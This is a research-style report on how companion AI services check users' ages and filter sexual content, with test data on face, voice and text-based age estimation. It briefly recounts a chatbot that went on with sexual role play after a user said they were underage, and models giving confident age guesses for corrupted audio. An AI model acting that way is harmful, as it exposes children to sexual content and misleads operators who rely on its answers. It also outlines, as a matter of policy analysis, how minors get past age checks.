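# Can companion AI operators reliably keep sexual interactions away from minors?

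## Companion AI, its operators and the kinds of age check

Companion AI is a chatbot service designed for an ongoing personal relationship or role play. The user talks by text or voice with a simulated friend, partner or fictional character, often over weeks or months, and the software keeps details from earlier conversations. Well-known examples include Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini use the same kind of technology, but their makers market them mainly as tools for finding information and getting work done. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two by marketing in *Talking to machines*, a survey report for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. They add that the distinction is blurring because assistants now also offer memory and humanlike conversation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes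 companions as offering a cast of characters with distinct personalities, some ready-made and some created by other users, and this still sets them apart from assistants.

Some companion AI services allow sexual talk, and teenagers use them. The operator, the company that runs the service and deals with its users, is the first party responsible for keeping that talk away from teenagers. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), by the British research institute Autonomy, put the worldwide audience for English-language companion apps at over 16 million people a day and 68 million a month.

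### From the user's message to the reply

A companion service runs on a language model, a program that generates text in response to text. The operator may own the model, take a free one that hobbyists have adapted, or use one from another company, the model provider, often through a paid interface (an API). Most operators mix these. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* draws on answers that four operators were legally required to give about July to September 2025. It reports that about a third of Character.AI's models were its own and about half were commercial models that another company had already adapted. Two thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial ones, and all of Chub AI's came from the hobbyist community.

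The operator adds a system prompt (standing instructions on tone, role and limits), character descriptions, filters, and an app or website around the model. A distribution platform, usually Apple's or Google's app store, gets the app onto the phone.

Suppose a 15-year-old downloads such an app and sends a suggestive message to one of the characters. Between the download and the aftermath of the reply, a control can act at seven points:

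1. The app store can refuse the download, or pass the app an age signal, which is an age band without the exact birth date. In the months eSafety studied, Apple's store checked age only where parental controls were on.
2. At sign-up, the operator can check the user's age and attach the result to the account.
3. The operator can limit which characters the account reaches. Character.AI offered under-18s a narrower set, and Chai removed characters from its public feed and default search when its software flagged them as inappropriate for children.
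4. An input filter can inspect the message before it reaches the model. The simplest filters look for words on a blocklist. Others are classifiers, programs that score a text for sexual content or self-harm. At Chai, a flagged message went to a different model, one with special training in turning such requests down.
5. The model can generate a refusal. Whether it does depends on its training data, on any later fine-tuning (extra training for a narrower job) and on the text in front of it: the system prompt, the character description, the recent conversation and the new message.
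6. An output filter can inspect the reply and block it before it appears on the screen.
7. Afterwards, moderators can act on a complaint, and the operator can restrict or close the account.

One company may not hold all seven. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and handled that model's safeguards; the partner checked what went into the model but not what came out. An operator that rents a model may not know what data it was trained on, though it can still filter messages and replies. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all used past chats to fine-tune their models, so sexual conversations that the screening misses can affect later replies to other people.

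### Two separate tasks

The app store and the sign-up page check who the user is, while the character list, the filters and the model determine what that person receives. Only a field in the account record connects the two, and either side can fail. If the age check wrongly marks a 15-year-old as an adult, even the strictest teen mode does nothing, because the teenager is not in it. If the check is right but the software never uses the result to change the filters, the check has no effect on what the teenager receives.

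*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes one user's account of the second failure. The user recalled that a chatbot began flirting during role play and, after being told the user was underage, continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact between the characters. One recollection can't show how often this happens, but it does show that information about a user's age can be in the conversation without affecting the chatbot's reply.

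Limiting content is also harder for a chatbot than for a pornography site. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), the owner of a pornography site can label its library and put it behind a gate, while a chatbot generates each reply only when somebody types, and the same message can produce a harmless reply once and a sexual one the next time. The article describes two designs. An operator can run a separate, restricted product for minors, or it can run one product and tighten the filters according to the user's age. The first makes it clear which environment a child is in, but a teenager who finds it dull may move to a service with no age check, which is known as displacement. The second avoids splitting the product but depends entirely on the filters.

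Both designs require the operator to decide what to limit. Explicit role play clearly counts. Romantic role play counts once it turns sexual, which can happen gradually, with no single message marking the change. Generated nude or sexual images and sexual voice replies also count. eSafety treats most audio models as software that reads text aloud, so a sexual voice reply is best caught by checking the text behind it. eSafety's definition of pornography covers strong sexual writing as well as pictures. The survey questions in *Talking to machines* are broader and include chat about kissing. A 14-year-old's question about contraception fits none of these categories, but a filter that blocks every mention of sex will block it too. Material that sexualises children is unlawful in Australia whatever the user's age, so no age check can make it acceptable.

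### Kinds of age check

Age assurance is any method of finding out a user's age or age band. The weakest method is self-declaration, where the user gives a birth date or ticks a box and nobody checks it. All four operators in eSafety's inquiry relied on self-declaration, app-store ratings or both. In the United States, this practice has legal origins. *Child safety vs privacy*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how the federal children's privacy law came to let companies accept a ticked box without checking it.

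Age verification establishes age from a record such as an identity document, a bank record or a digital credential. For example, a user photographs a driving licence and software reads the birth date. This method is fairly dependable for people who have the document, but Transformer cites a University of Maryland estimate that 2.6 million Americans have no government identification.

Age estimation uses a physical trait, usually the face. The user looks into the phone's camera and the software returns an estimated age, such as 22. Age inference uses behaviour, account data or writing, such as a user's repeated mentions of homework and a form teacher. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) presents a system that gathers such evidence across a whole conversation. According to its ethical statement, the output is a risk assessment that does not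 verify legal age and should not trigger high-stakes automated action by itself.

Sources use these terms differently. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) distinguishes verification, estimation and inference in the same way, but excludes self-declaration because that involves no technical identification of minors. In Transformer's article, "inference" means linking an account that only an adult could hold, such as a credit card, and "estimation" means judging age from behaviour. An accuracy figure for "estimation" may therefore refer to estimating age from faces in one source and from shopping habits in another.

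Age signals from a phone or an app store can fit any of these categories, depending on how the age was determined. Apple uses a birth date that someone, ideally a parent, enters when setting up the device, and Google uses data it already has. If a parent enters a false date, every app that relies on the signal gets the wrong age.

### False acceptance and false rejection

An age check makes a false acceptance when it treats a minor as an adult, and a false rejection when it treats an adult as a minor. Engineers often call one of these errors a "false positive", but which one depends on whether the test is designed to detect adults or minors.

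Reducing one kind of error, passing minors or blocking adults, tends to increase the other because the two groups' estimated ages overlap. If a face scan is commonly off by two or three years, some 17-year-olds will come out as 19 and some 19-year-olds as 17, so no pass mark separates them. The usual remedy is a buffer threshold, a pass mark above the legal age. The invented numbers below show its effect when 1,000 minors aged 14 to 17 and 1,000 adults aged 18 to 30 take the same test.

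| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors let in (false acceptances) | Adults turned away (false rejections) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 120 | 90 |
| 21 | 30 | 260 |
| 25 | 4 | 540 |

The number of adults turned away for each additional minor kept out depends on the share of minors among the people who arrive. If only 50 of every 1,000 are minors, raising the minimum estimated age from 18 to 25 keeps out about six more minors and turns away some 430 more adults. Losing those adults matters to an operator that depends on subscriptions. The operator can offer them a second check, such as a document, and a more accurate estimator would reduce both errors. Inferring age from a person's writing involves the same trade-off, and so do content filters, where a stricter setting blocks more sexual replies and more innocent ones.

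The table leaves out circumvention. A minor can pass a check by using an older sibling's face or licence, even if the software reads the sibling's age correctly.

### How many minors use these services

An Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues is the most useful for this question because it counts companions separately from assistants. They questioned 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Of these children, 78% had used an assistant and 8% had used a companion, which would be about 200,000 companion users nationally. Half of the companion users had used one in the past four weeks. Six of the eleven companion apps in the published results had adults-only terms of use, and 2% of the children had used an adults-only companion, which would be around 50,000 nationally.

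Use varied between groups, with 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition having tried a companion, and 27% of teenagers who described themselves as gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse, though that group had only 96 people. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of those whose child had used an assistant.

In the survey by Herbert and colleagues, 7% of teenagers who had used any chatbot had received nude or sexual images or had taken part in sexual interactions, including 4% who had chatted about kissing or sex. The survey did not establish who started these exchanges, and it pooled companions with assistants, so it gives no exposure rate for companions alone. The true numbers may also be higher, because the children were recruited from a commercial online panel through their parents, and a child who hides an app from a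 parent has reason not to report it.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions. Most of the gap with Australia's 8% probably comes from the study's definition of AI companions, which included ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them as companions. The group's press release for the study, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), reported that about a third of teenagers had used them for social interaction or relationships, a category that ranges from conversation practice to romance.

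The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked more specific questions in autumn 2025. Its report *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support. An earlier Pew report found that 9% of US teenagers used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. In Australia, 10% of teenagers had used a companion of any kind. A reasonable estimate is therefore that about one teenager in ten uses a dedicated companion service in both countries, while a much larger group uses general assistants in companion-like ways.

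Minimum ages have not kept younger children off chatbots in general. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026) reported use by 36% of American 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, which includes much besides sexual content. Only a third of that 17% had told a trusted adult, which suggests that complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens.

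### What "reliably" could mean

In the strictest sense, "reliably" means that no minor ever has a sexual interaction with a companion. Nobody in the field promises this. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that no age verification system comes close to perfect. Tech Policy Press makes the same point about filters, because replies vary by chance and some users try to break the safeguards. Banning sexual content for everyone would remove the need to know users' ages, but it would not guarantee this standard either. OpenAI had such a ban in September 2025, and its safeguards still failed at times.

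A second reading is that exposure should be rare, which means little without a number and a denominator. If a filter missed one sexual reply in every thousand, and each miss were independent of the others, a teenager who prompted twenty sexual replies a day for fifty days would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If an age check stopped 99% of the 50,000 or so Australian children who have used adults-only companions, about 500 would still get through. Whether either result counts as rare is a judgement about harm, and making it requires knowing the residual exposure, which is the number or share of minors who still reach sexual interactions after all the controls have acted.

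Under the third reading, an operator is reliable if it has taken all reasonable steps. Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations use similar language. This standard is the easiest to apply, because a regulator can ask an operator what safeguards it has, and it is fair to a company that a determined 17-year-old has deceived. But an operator can meet it while minors are still exposed to sexual interactions at a rate nobody has measured. eSafety did not technically test the four operators' answers, so its findings describe the safeguards they reported having and do not show how often children received sexual replies.

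## Laboratory tests of age checks using faces, voices and documents

An operator that wants a better age check than a typed birth date can check a user's face, voice or identity document. Face-based age estimation has by far the most public test data, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run an open evaluation of it since 2023. Tests of voice and document checks are fewer and harder to compare.

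### From a photograph to a decision

An age estimation program calculates an age in years from a photograph of a face. Developers train it on photographs of people whose ages they know, adjusting the program until its estimates come close to the true ages. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the main NIST publication on the subject, distinguishes age estimation from face recognition. Recognition compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, so somebody has to store the first one. Estimation needs only one photograph, which the operator can delete as soon as the program returns an age.

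No program responds only to age. Its estimates can also change with lighting, focus, glasses, make-up and the shape of a person's jaw. NIST ran the first six algorithms it tested on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000 in nearly the same pose. The algorithms nearly always overestimated his age, often by about five years, and their estimates rose and fell from one day to the next. In a one-minute phone video of a NIST researcher, the estimates changed between frames even while he sat still, and changed more when he talked, smiled or frowned.

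A lasting error will probably let a 16-year-old who looks 25 pass on every attempt, while an error that varies between attempts may let a 16-year-old fail three times and pass on the fourth, if the app allows four. An earlier photograph taken at a known age can correct part of the lasting error. *FATE*, a 2025 conference talk by Hanaoka, reported that using one cut an algorithm's average error from 3.0 years to 2.0. But a new user of a companion app has no such photograph on file.

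Under the buffer threshold NIST calls "Challenge 25", the app admits anyone with an estimated age of 25 or more and asks everyone else for further proof. Someone with an estimated age of 23 may be an adult, but the face alone isn't enough to establish that, so the second check determines whether they are admitted.

### NIST's photographs and measures

Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. The August 2025 edition covers 33 prototype algorithms, so the versions companies sell may perform differently. The photographs come from four government collections. Hanaoka gave their sizes in the talk, and NIST (2026) describes their origins on its results pages.

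| Image set | Photographs | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | At US consulates in Mexico; a few are photographs of prints |
| Border crossing | 2.7 million | With an officer's webcam, often in poor light or with the head turned |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | After arrest in the United States, facing the camera |
| Application | 1.1 million | At US immigration offices, with a plain background and no glasses |

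NIST's best-known measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the software judges one 17-year-old to be 14 and another to be 20, the mean absolute error is three years, although only the second estimate could let a minor in. On the visa photographs, the best algorithm's error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. For people aged 18 to 24 in the application photographs, the August 2025 errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. Hanaoka and colleagues warn against judging age checks by this measure because it does not show how many errors are large overestimates.

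A more useful measure is the share of people aged x whom the software judges to be at least y. When x is 17 and y is 25, this is the false acceptance rate for 17-year-olds at a buffer threshold of 25. (NIST calls it a false positive rate.)

### How many minors pass at 25

The Challenge 25 figure that companies and the trade press quote covers only 17-year-olds. For the first round, in May 2024, Hanaoka and colleagues list values from 0.047 to 0.353 across six algorithms for 17-year-olds in the application photographs. The best algorithm therefore let through about 5 in every 100, and the worst about 35.

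The best result has improved since then. By autumn 2024 the French company Idemia had reached a rate of 0.024, plus or minus 0.011, according to *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*, on the trade news site Biometric Update. A second Idemia algorithm had a rate of 0.019 in August 2025. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate, 0.017, plus or minus 0.010, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. NIST has since added more entries, including one from the American company Bynn Intelligence, listed on its pages in July 2026.

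The last three of those leading results differ too little, given their margins of error, to show that the best algorithm has improved since autumn 2024. But weaker developers have clearly caught up. Dermalog's two earlier algorithms let through 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds.

Younger teenagers pass less often. Idemia's second algorithm judged 0.1% of 14-year-olds, 0.5% of 15-year-olds and 0.8% of 16-year-olds to be at least 25. For the third algorithm from Yoti, a British company, the figures were 1.0%, 1.7% and 3.9%, and 6.7% for 17-year-olds. The weakest of the 33 algorithms let through a quarter of the 14-year-olds and half of the 17-year-olds. Within the same edition, the worst algorithm wrongly accepted 17-year-olds 27 times as often as the best. An operator that says only that it uses face estimation gives no real indication of how many minors it keeps out.

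### What the same threshold does to young adults

NIST publishes pass rates by single year of age for twelve groups (two sexes and six regions of birth). The following results are averages across the twelve groups for the algorithm from the company Regula, one of the most accurate in the August 2025 edition.

| True age | Judged at least 25, application photographs | Judged at least 25, border webcam photographs |
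|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 12% | 19% |
| 22 | 27% | 34% |
| 24 | 50% | 52% |
| 25 | 61% | 61% |
| 30 | 95% | 91% |

An 18-year-old is hardly more likely to pass than a 17-year-old. If each year of age from 18 to 24 is weighted equally, 22% of these young adults pass on the application photographs, and the other 78% need a second check, such as a document check. Among 18-year-olds alone, 96% need one. An operator that offers no second check therefore turns away most adults under 25.

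The share of adults sent to a second check is much lower when the calculation includes older adults. With every age from 18 to 71 weighted equally, Regula's algorithm sends about one adult in eight. The 78% figure is more relevant to a companion service with many users in their early twenties.

Raising the threshold to 28 reduces the share of 17-year-olds who pass from 2.4% to 0.5%, and raises the share of all adults who need a second check from 13% to 19%. Whether that is worth doing depends on the second check. Sending more people to it adds little burden if it is quick and hard to cheat, but if most teenagers can pass it with a parent's card, a stricter face threshold merely moves them to the weaker test.

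### Differences by sex, region of birth and image quality

Most of the algorithms overestimate girls' ages more often than boys'. At a threshold of 25, Yoti's third algorithm accepted 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 in the application photographs. Regula's accepted 0.3% of boys and 1.2% of girls. A few algorithms overestimate boys' ages more often. The first algorithm from Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company, accepted 25% of boys and 18% of girls.

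NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and compares people born in six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, South Asia, South East Asia and East Asia. The comparison leaves out people born in Western Europe, the Americas and Australia, where much of the regulation of companion AI is taking shape. NIST does not measure skin tone from the photographs because Hanaoka and colleagues consider that technically problematic, and because an algorithm may respond to many other inherited features, such as cheekbones or eyebrows.

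Accuracy differs widely between demographic groups. Neurotechnology's first algorithm judged 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa to be at least 25, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Regula's algorithm made the same error for 9% of West African girls, 7% of East African girls and none of the Eastern European boys in the sample. Hanaoka reported mean absolute errors from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women, for people aged 14 to 30 in good photographs.

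An age check that wrongly accepts more minors from one group usually also accepts more of that group's adults. With Regula's algorithm at a threshold of 25, 66% of 24-year-old West African women pass, compared with 30% of East Asian men of the same age, but West African teenage girls are also less well protected than East Asian teenage boys.

Newer algorithms have narrowed some of these gaps. The second version of Neurotechnology's algorithm cut the rate for West African boys from 84% to 10%, but the rate for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%. In February 2026 the American company ROC reached an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest so far, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In the May 2026 update, two more companies recorded lower errors for East African women, and Biometric Update said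 demographic differences were shrinking among the newest entries.

A gap between groups can be narrower in percentage points but wider as a ratio. NIST summarises inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every group has the same error rate. For 17-year-olds of both sexes from three regions, the weakest algorithm in the 2025 edition scored 0.15 but let through between a third and two thirds of every group. Regula's scored 0.76 and let through between 0% and 7%. Regula's algorithm protects all six groups better, even though its errors are spread far more unevenly. The error rates matter more than the coefficient for judging how many minors get in.

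Photograph quality has an effect of similar size. On border webcam pictures, Regula's false acceptance rate for 17-year-olds rises from 2.4% to 6.7%, and for East and West African girls it reaches 17%. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* reported that the best rate in the first round was also much worse on border pictures, at 13.0%. Glasses increased the errors of four of the first six algorithms.

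A sign-up selfie is probably between the two image sets in quality. Phone cameras are better than an old border webcam, and an app can tell the user to take off glasses or move into the light. NIST's evaluation excludes such interactive sessions, so it does not show how much this guidance helps. Retakes also give a minor who failed the first time another chance to pass.

### Estimating age from speech

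A voice companion already receives its user's speech, so it could estimate age without a camera or a document. Specialised classifiers can sort children's speech into age groups fairly well, but companion services run on language models. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models that accept audio could estimate a speaker's age.

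The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and its successor, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni on recordings of 278 American children aged 5 to about 11. For each recording, they asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, asking each question three times.

The models judged a child to be over 13 in between 2.5% and 42.5% of their usable answers, depending on the model and the recordings. Every model that answered also judged some children to be over 18. GPT-4o Audio Preview was wrong in 2.5% of its answers on clips of about 30 seconds, and in 42.5% when the researchers cut the same clips to about six seconds.

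On one set of short clips of children between 5 and 10, Gemini's mean absolute error was 1.5 years. Answering "7" every time would have given an error of 1.1 years, so Gemini's result doesn't show that it estimated age better than the face tests did for Eastern European men, where the error was 1.8 years.

When the researchers added background noise, 6.1% of Gemini's answers wrongly placed a child over 13. They asked about each child 27 times, and Gemini gave at least one wrong answer for 68% of the children. The 68% figure is more relevant if an app lets users retry until they pass.

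Many voice products transcribe speech and give the language model only the text, which removes pitch and pronunciation. Using only transcripts, Gemini and GPT-4o each classified more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13. With audio of the same speech, Gemini made this error in 11.6% of its answers and GPT-4o in 2.5%.

None of the three failures in the paper's title produced an error message. A software library encoded the recordings twice before sending them to Gemini, so the model received an unreadable string of characters. Gemini still returned confident age estimates, averaging 37 years for children whose average age was 7, and described their voices as mature and adult. After the researchers updated the library, the estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

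Midway through the study, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview. Its successor refused to answer either yes-or-no question in all 924 attempts at each, and never gave an age when asked for one. An age check that a company had tested on the old model would have behaved very differently as soon as the new one replaced it.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers about the same clip, a model classed the speaker as over 18 but not over 13. On one set of recordings, Nemotron classed the speaker as over 13 in 39.5% of cases but gave a numerical age above 13 in only 8.9%.

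An app also has to decide what to do when the model gives no answer. GPT-4o's 42.5% error rate on the six-second clips counts only valid answers. The rate becomes 14.7% if the app treats every unanswered case as a child, and 80.1% if it treats every one as old enough. Requiring both a "yes" and a numerical estimate of at least 13 brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recordings. Retries weakened this check too, and in one combination 23.6% of the children still got through at least once.

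All the speakers were under 13, so the study can't show whether a voice check could tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, as an adults-only companion would need to do, or how many adults it would turn away. A 9-year-old should be easier to identify as a minor than a 17-year-old. Newer models than Gemini 2.5 Flash may well judge voices better, but they would not have fixed the failures caused by recordings that didn't arrive intact.

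### Documents, face matching and liveness detection

Document-checking software looks for signs of forgery and then reads the birth date, so it doesn't have to estimate age. A genuine document therefore distinguishes someone who has just turned 18 from a 17-year-old, which is difficult to do with face estimation. NIST's age evaluation does not cover documents.

A person can present someone else's genuine licence, so many services also ask for a selfie and compare it with the portrait on the document. Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, measures how similar the lists are, and accepts the pair if the similarity is above a set score. The software can wrongly accept someone using another person's document, called a false match, or wrongly reject the document's owner, called a false non-match. Raising the required score reduces false matches but increases false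 non-matches.

In NIST's separate face recognition tests, the best algorithms wrongly reject well under 1% of pairs of good photographs of the same person and accept almost no pairs of strangers. Error rates for random pairs of people are too optimistic for detecting borrowed licences, because a teenager is likely to borrow from someone they know. An older brother or sister is an obvious lender and may look similar, and the portrait may be small and several years old.

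Matching also fails if the user can pass by holding up a picture of the licence holder. Liveness detection is meant to prevent this. Passive versions check an ordinary image for traces of a screen, a paper edge or a mask, while active versions require the user to turn their head or respond to changing light. The software can also accept a fake or reject a live person. A false video fed directly to the app in place of the camera's picture requires separate safeguards, because nothing fake appears in front of the lens.

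In 2023, NIST tested 82 passive liveness detection programs from 45 developers against nine kinds of fake. Some were good at detecting two or three kinds, but none caught all nine. Programs and fakes have changed since then, and the test did not cover active methods. The result is still a reason to ask an operator which attacks its supplier has tested, because products described as having liveness detection vary widely in strength. Hanaoka told the 2025 conference that an age estimation system in real use will usually need liveness detection too.

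With a digital credential, a bank or government app that has already established a person's age can confirm to the operator that the user is over 18, without sharing a name or birth date. The accuracy depends on how carefully the issuer checked the person's age and on whether the person holding the phone is the one who was given the credential.

The broadest independent comparison of these methods was Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the government commissioned before its minimum age for social media took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, ran the trial and published the results in 2025. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 providers. These included document checks, credentials, age estimation and age inference, as well as systems that start with a light check and require stronger proof only from people near the age limit.

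The trial's main conclusion was that age checks can be private, robust and effective, and that there are no substantial technological obstacles to them. It also found that no single method suits every service, and that some providers were preparing to keep more personal data than they needed. An Australian operator therefore can't credibly say that nothing suitable exists. However, the trial does not establish how many minors would pass a given check on a given companion app, because it tested whether the technology could work across many products and purposes and did not follow teenagers trying to get into one service.

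### From a test score to a sign-up page

The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms distinguish between accuracy, reliability and robustness, though a single test score can hide the differences. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* explains that accuracy is how well a method places people above or below an age limit, reliability is whether it works consistently in real conditions, and robustness is how well it resists circumvention, particularly by minors. NIST's face evaluation measures accuracy, and its border photographs give some idea of reliability. It does not test disguises, cosmetics or any other attempt to deceive the software.

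That omission matters because the photographs show people applying for visas or crossing borders, who have no reason to look older than they are. A 16-year-old trying to reach an adults-only companion does have a reason, and can choose the lighting, the make-up and when to take the picture. NIST's rates are also per photograph, and a minor may try more than once. If three attempts each had an independent 2.4% chance of success, 7% of 17-year-olds would get through. Repeated attempts would in fact add less than this, though still something, because part of the error in estimating a person's age stays the same from one picture to the next.

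If a minor borrows an adult's licence, the software may read it correctly, and a laboratory test of document reading would count that as a success. Face matching and liveness detection would make this harder, but only if the operator has bought them and switched them on. They don't stop an adult from completing the check and then handing the phone to a minor.

How many minors pass an age check also depends heavily on settings the operator chooses, which laboratories don't control. One algorithm in NIST's 2025 edition failed to return an age for 4.3% of the border photographs. If an app admits users when the algorithm returns no age, these failures alone could let in more 17-year-olds than the best algorithm's estimation errors do. The operator might also exempt existing accounts or allow unlimited retries. If it licensed the algorithm with the 1.7% false acceptance rate but set the pass mark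 at 18 to avoid losing young customers, it would admit many times that share of 17-year-olds.

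## Experiments on recognising minors from what they write

People talk to a companion for weeks, which gives the operator evidence of age that a sign-up form doesn't. Someone who entered a false birth date may later mention that they are 15, that they have a maths test on Friday, or that their mother takes the phone away at ten. Software can look for such clues without asking the user to do anything. It can be a classifier trained for the purpose or a language model that is given the conversation and asked about the user's age.

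### What a conversation gives away

A stated age or birth date is the clearest clue that a user is a minor. A school year is nearly as good, since an American in the sixth grade is usually 11 or 12. Homework topics, parental rules, favourite programmes, spelling and the hours when someone is free to chat are weaker clues. Adults also watch cartoons and misspell words, so one weak clue means little unless others support it.

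Strong clues to a user's age are scarce. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed 1.24 million messages donated by adult ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the messages contained personal information, but only about one in 200 revealed an age. People may well tell a companion more about themselves than they would tell a general assistant, though this study can't show that.

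Clues can also mislead because they may describe someone other than the user. A father asking for help with his son's fractions may type the same question as the son. Teachers write about homework, and adult students write about exams and term dates. A 40-year-old describing how classmates bullied her at 14 may use a teenager's vocabulary. In role play, an adult may play a pupil at a school for wizards, while a 14-year-old may play a starship captain with a wife and two children. Software that mistakes the character's age for the user's could wrongly reject the adult and accept the child.

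### An audit of five general chatbots

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tests whether chatbots can recognise children and whether recognising them has any effect. Researchers ran 1,050 automated experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. All five companies barred children under 13, except that Google let them use Gemini with a parent's consent.

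The researchers wrote prompts as if from children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and smaller sets as if from teenagers and adults. Some of the children's prompts stated an age, birthday or school year. Others only implied an age, for example through a sum about coins or a question about a television series. After each prompt, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age, and counted any guess under 13 as correct for a child. At the end, they asked for a poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still respond.

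When a prompt stated the child's age, 93% of the guesses were correct in single-prompt conversations and 99% in longer ones. When prompts only implied the age, accuracy was 19% after one prompt and averaged 42% after six in the same conversation, ranging from 67% for the 5-year-old to 7% for the 11-year-old. Spelling probably explains much of the difference between the children, because the 5-year-old's prompts were full of mistakes and the 11-year-old's had almost none.

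In some of the failures, the chatbots refused to guess the user's age. They gave estimates less readily for children than for teenagers or adults, and the researchers suspect that companies prefer not to acknowledge young users. But the teenage and adult prompts, about advanced school exams or salary negotiations, may have contained more clues about age.

The 42% figure is too pessimistic for a service with an age limit of 18. The audit counted a guess of 15 for an 11-year-old as an error, but that guess would still keep the child out of an adults-only companion. The chatbots also placed the imaginary teenager between 13 and 17 in 78% of single-prompt conversations and 87% of guesses in longer ones. However, those prompts described a fairly stereotypical American high-school student rather than a teenager of any particular age.

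No chatbot ended any of the 720 conversations with an imaginary child, even after a prompt stated the child's age. In two conversations, the chatbot suggested talking to a trusted adult. In another, ChatGPT correctly calculated from a birth date that the user was 5, then gave the user's age as 16 in its next reply.

The researchers then built a chatbot on Google's Gemini 3. They instructed it in the system prompt to keep a running estimate of the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of 60 single-prompt conversations that stated a child's age, and every longer conversation with an imaginary child before the fourth request for an age guess. At least on these prompts, a written instruction was therefore enough to make the chatbot act when it recognised a child.

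Adults wrote all the prompts, and real children may reveal their age more or less often than the prompts did. The audit concentrated on under-13s. It used the chatbots without logging in, so it doesn't measure the account-level age prediction that OpenAI has since introduced.

Stewart and colleagues gave language models transcripts of speech from 250 real children aged about 8 to 11. From about 30 seconds of speech, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the speaker to be over 18 in 29.7% of its answers, and GPT-4o did so in 7.7%. Cutting the transcripts to about six seconds raised Gemini's error rate to 52.5% but lowered GPT-4o's to 1.3%. Nemotron's answers were as inconsistent on the short transcripts as on audio. It put the children's average age at 22 but classed them as over 13 only 1.2% of the time. Typed messages would offer one more clue, the child's own spelling, which transcripts lack. Even so,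 an operator can't assume that a model's answer depends more on the child than on the length of the text or the wording of the question.

### Tying each clue to the speaker

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* deals directly with the problem of whom a clue describes. Its researchers, at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, built a system around Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap language model. The system works in five steps:

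1. It decides whether the conversation calls for an age check at all. A single school word or an emotional message is not enough.
2. It records whom each clue describes. Facts about other people, memories of school, quoted text and the chatbot's own guesses don't count as evidence about the speaker.
3. It backs each remaining clue with a short quotation that software can find in the conversation.
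4. It weighs the clues. A current school assignment or a lasting adult responsibility comes first, while mood, writing style and family quarrels matter only if several agree and nothing stronger contradicts them.
5. It labels the speaker a minor or an adult and gives a confidence score.

Suppose a user writes that her daughter has exams next week and that she remembers feeling sick before her own. The message mentions school exams twice, but neither mention suggests that the writer is a minor, because one is about her daughter and the other is about her past. If another user writes that Mum wants the phone back by nine, the parental rule applies to the writer now, which suggests that the writer may be a minor.

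When the system has too little evidence, it returns the adult label. The researchers point out that this doesn't establish adulthood. An operator that opened sexual content to everyone with that label would be treating a lack of evidence about age as proof that a user is 18 or over. It could instead keep users in a restricted mode until it had positive evidence that they were adults.

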